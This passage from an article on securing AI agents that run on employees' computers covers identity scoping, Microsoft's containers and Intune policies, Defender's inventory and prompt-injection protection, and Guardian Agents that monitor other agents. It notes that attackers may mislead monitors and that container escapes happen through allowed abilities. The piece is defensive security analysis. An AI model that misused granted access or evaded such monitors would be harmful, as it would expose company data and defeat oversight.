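**A request with both identities** avoids that problem if the service checks both. If U is the set of things the user may do and A is the set that the company has approved for the agent, the agent may do only what lies in both sets:

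**U ∩ A**

Suppose the employee who wants a sales report can open 40 SharePoint sites. The company has approved the agent for six, five of which are among her 40. If the agent uses her login, it can open all 40. If it uses its own account, it can open six, including one she isn't allowed to see. If it uses both identities, it can open five, and the log records both the agent and the employee.

The second identity also helps when a company's rules depend on the user's circumstances. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) gives the example of an employee whose laptop fails the company's security checks. The company blocks her from its resources, but she may be able to ask an agent to fetch the information from her inbox. A service that could identify whom the agent was acting for could block the agent too.

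Microsoft is moving towards this third arrangement. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that the company is extending Entra Agent ID, its identity system for agents, to agents on local computers. Microsoft aims to separate a person's actions from those an agent takes on their behalf.

Microsoft also offers a compromise for coding agents, described in *Build and run agents locally on Windows*. The agent stays in the user's session, but Windows can tag the processes and access tokens it uses. The developer keeps her usual tools, and the security team gets a better record. However, the tag helps only if the receiving system preserves it. An older server may record only the developer's name, and if the agent clicks a button in a browser she opened herself, the website has no obvious way to distinguish that click from hers.

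For work in an employer's systems, the best of the three options is for the agent to carry both identities, wherever the services support it. Giving the agent its own account is reasonable for scheduled jobs, which run without a particular person at the keyboard.

### Which controls companies can use

Microsoft announced several of these controls well before companies could use them.

| Control | Purpose | Status |
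|---|---|---|
| Process and session containers | Enforce a developer's policy | Released on 7 October 2026 |
| Agent 365 discovery | List local agents in Microsoft's management console | Began in May with OpenClaw; Microsoft announced an expansion in October |
| Intune containment policies | Let a company set its own limits for agents that use MXC | Private preview on 20 November, for process containers only |
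| Entra identities for local agents | Separate the agent's activity from the employee's | "Soon" on 7 October; Microsoft gave more detail on 19 October |
| Agent 365 management of containers | Apply policies and monitor agents across a company | "Soon" on 7 October |
| Dynamic Permissions | Grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards | Announced on 19 October |

The delay is clearest in the policies for Intune, the service companies use to manage employees' devices. In its June post, Microsoft wrote that teams "can use" Intune to require MXC isolation with rules about files. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) listed the Intune policies among the features left for later when MXC came out in October, and six weeks after that they were still in private preview.

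In the preview Nair shows, an administrator creates a policy in Intune and applies it to every known agent that supports MXC or only to particular ones. For each folder, the administrator can deny access, allow reading, or allow both reading and writing. A set of limits can be saved and reused in other policies. These limits are independent of the ones chosen by the agent's developer, who wants the product to work for every customer and may grant more access than a particular company would.

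Dynamic Permissions, if they work as Microsoft describes, would come closest to limiting the agent to the one file, one folder and one recipient that the sales report needed, for only as long as the task lasts. The agent could never gain rights that its user lacks, and actions with larger consequences could require a person's approval. But deciding what a task needs is hard. "Prepare the quarterly report" doesn't name a spreadsheet, so either the employee has to choose the files or software has to infer them from her request. If that software is a model, it can misjudge what the user has authorised, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sometimes did.

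These controls are mostly for organisations. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026) presents the October features as part of Project Perception, Microsoft's AI-based security system, and Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription. A home user gets MXC through whichever agents support it, but has no security team to set policies for those agents.

### What an employer can see

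A company can set limits only for agents it knows about, and employees don't always ask before using them. Exame cites a PagerDuty survey of 1,250 professionals at companies with revenue above $500 million, in which 66% said they had used AI tools against their employer's policy. Microsoft's Defender already sorted local agents into categories, and after the expansion in October it was due to recognise 60 types, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

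An inventory shows that an agent is on a laptop but doesn't show much about what it could damage. Defender's exposure map also shows what the agent is connected to. In Shteinberg's example, one Amazon account connects the desktop assistant to stored data, virtual machines and an encryption key. The map shows these connections, but the assistant looks harmless if the security team examines only the laptop.

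The team can then narrow the account's permissions, which helps whether the agent, the employee or malware uses them. The map shows only what could happen, so to find out what the agent did, the team also needs logs that distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

Security staff can also search for agents that run with auto-approve under a privileged account. Either setting may be harmless alone, but together they let an agent change the operating system or other people's files without anyone's approval. A developer can create this combination without noticing if she starts a coding agent in a terminal she opened as administrator for another task. A search finds it only if traces of it remain when someone looks.

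Defender also has real-time protection meant to block prompt injection while an agent is running. Microsoft says it is available to all Windows customers, including home users. This protection has to recognise an attack to stop it, whereas a container can block a forbidden connection regardless of the reason for it. Microsoft's description of the feature gives no error rates, so it is hard to compare with Claude Code's classifier.

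The October announcement added Guardian Agents, AI agents that watch other agents. They investigate why an agent's risk has changed, recommend limits and can apply some of them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes Abdo's reason for controls outside the model: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority."

A Guardian Agent is outside the agent it watches, but it also relies on a model, so an attacker could try to mislead both. Microsoft responds that fixed controls surround the models and people keep the consequential decisions. If so, a Guardian Agent that can only tighten limits seems fairly safe, since its worst mistake would be to interrupt useful work. One that could also loosen limits would need much stronger evidence that it is safe.

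### How far to trust the containers

During the preview, Microsoft warned developers in the introduction to MXC's public code that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It acknowledged that some policies its tools generated were too permissive. On Windows, a policy could not yet list forbidden folders or filter connections by host. Session containers, Linux containers and micro virtual machines were all experimental.

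Some of this has changed. Intune's preview lets administrators deny access to a folder, and by October Clubic called only one of the four types, the micro virtual machine, experimental. But a general release shows that Microsoft considers the software ready, which is weaker evidence than a test by people who tried to break it. The October post says only that the container is "designed to prevent" a forbidden change, and Clubic's report on the release repeats Microsoft's description without any test results.

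Users can check for themselves whether the policy is active. IlSoftware.it suggests preparing a test folder without confidential files, asking the agent to create a report there, and then asking it to open a location that the policy forbids. This test doesn't show whether the container would withstand an attacker looking for a flaw in it.

A study like the one by Pirch and colleagues would be more informative if researchers ran the same attacks against an agent with and without each type of container. Pirch and colleagues found that most of their attacks still worked inside NemoClaw's container, partly because many of them misused abilities that the agent was supposed to have, so other containers may also fail to stop many attacks.

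MXC has the same limitation. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email can send the records to the wrong person without leaving its container. IlSoftware.it notes that outside tools and remote services need their own checks, since a container on the laptop cannot control what a mail server does with a valid request. Exame points out that Windows can enforce limits on which folders an agent may open, but the company still has to choose the folders and decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

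### Whether a separated agent still belongs to the category

A workstation agent acts with its user's access rights. An agent in a process container is still a workstation agent, because it runs in the user's session with a reduced set of those rights. In the formula for reach, the container increases B, the part that a sandbox blocks.

It is less obvious whether an agent in a session container meets the conditions. It runs on the user's computer but under another account, so it no longer has her rights on the device. If it also has its own mailbox and its own access to company systems, it fails the third condition and is closer to a server agent running on a laptop. Its mistakes can still harm the company, but they can't reach everything the user has accumulated over the years.

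Many people will probably use an agent that is only partly separated from them, because they want help with their own mail and documents. Once a user connects her mailbox, the agent acts there with her rights, whichever Windows account it runs under. It is then still a workstation agent for mail, though it is a separate user for local files. A company that moves its agents into their own Windows accounts should therefore also check each connected service, since an agent may still be signed in there as the employee.
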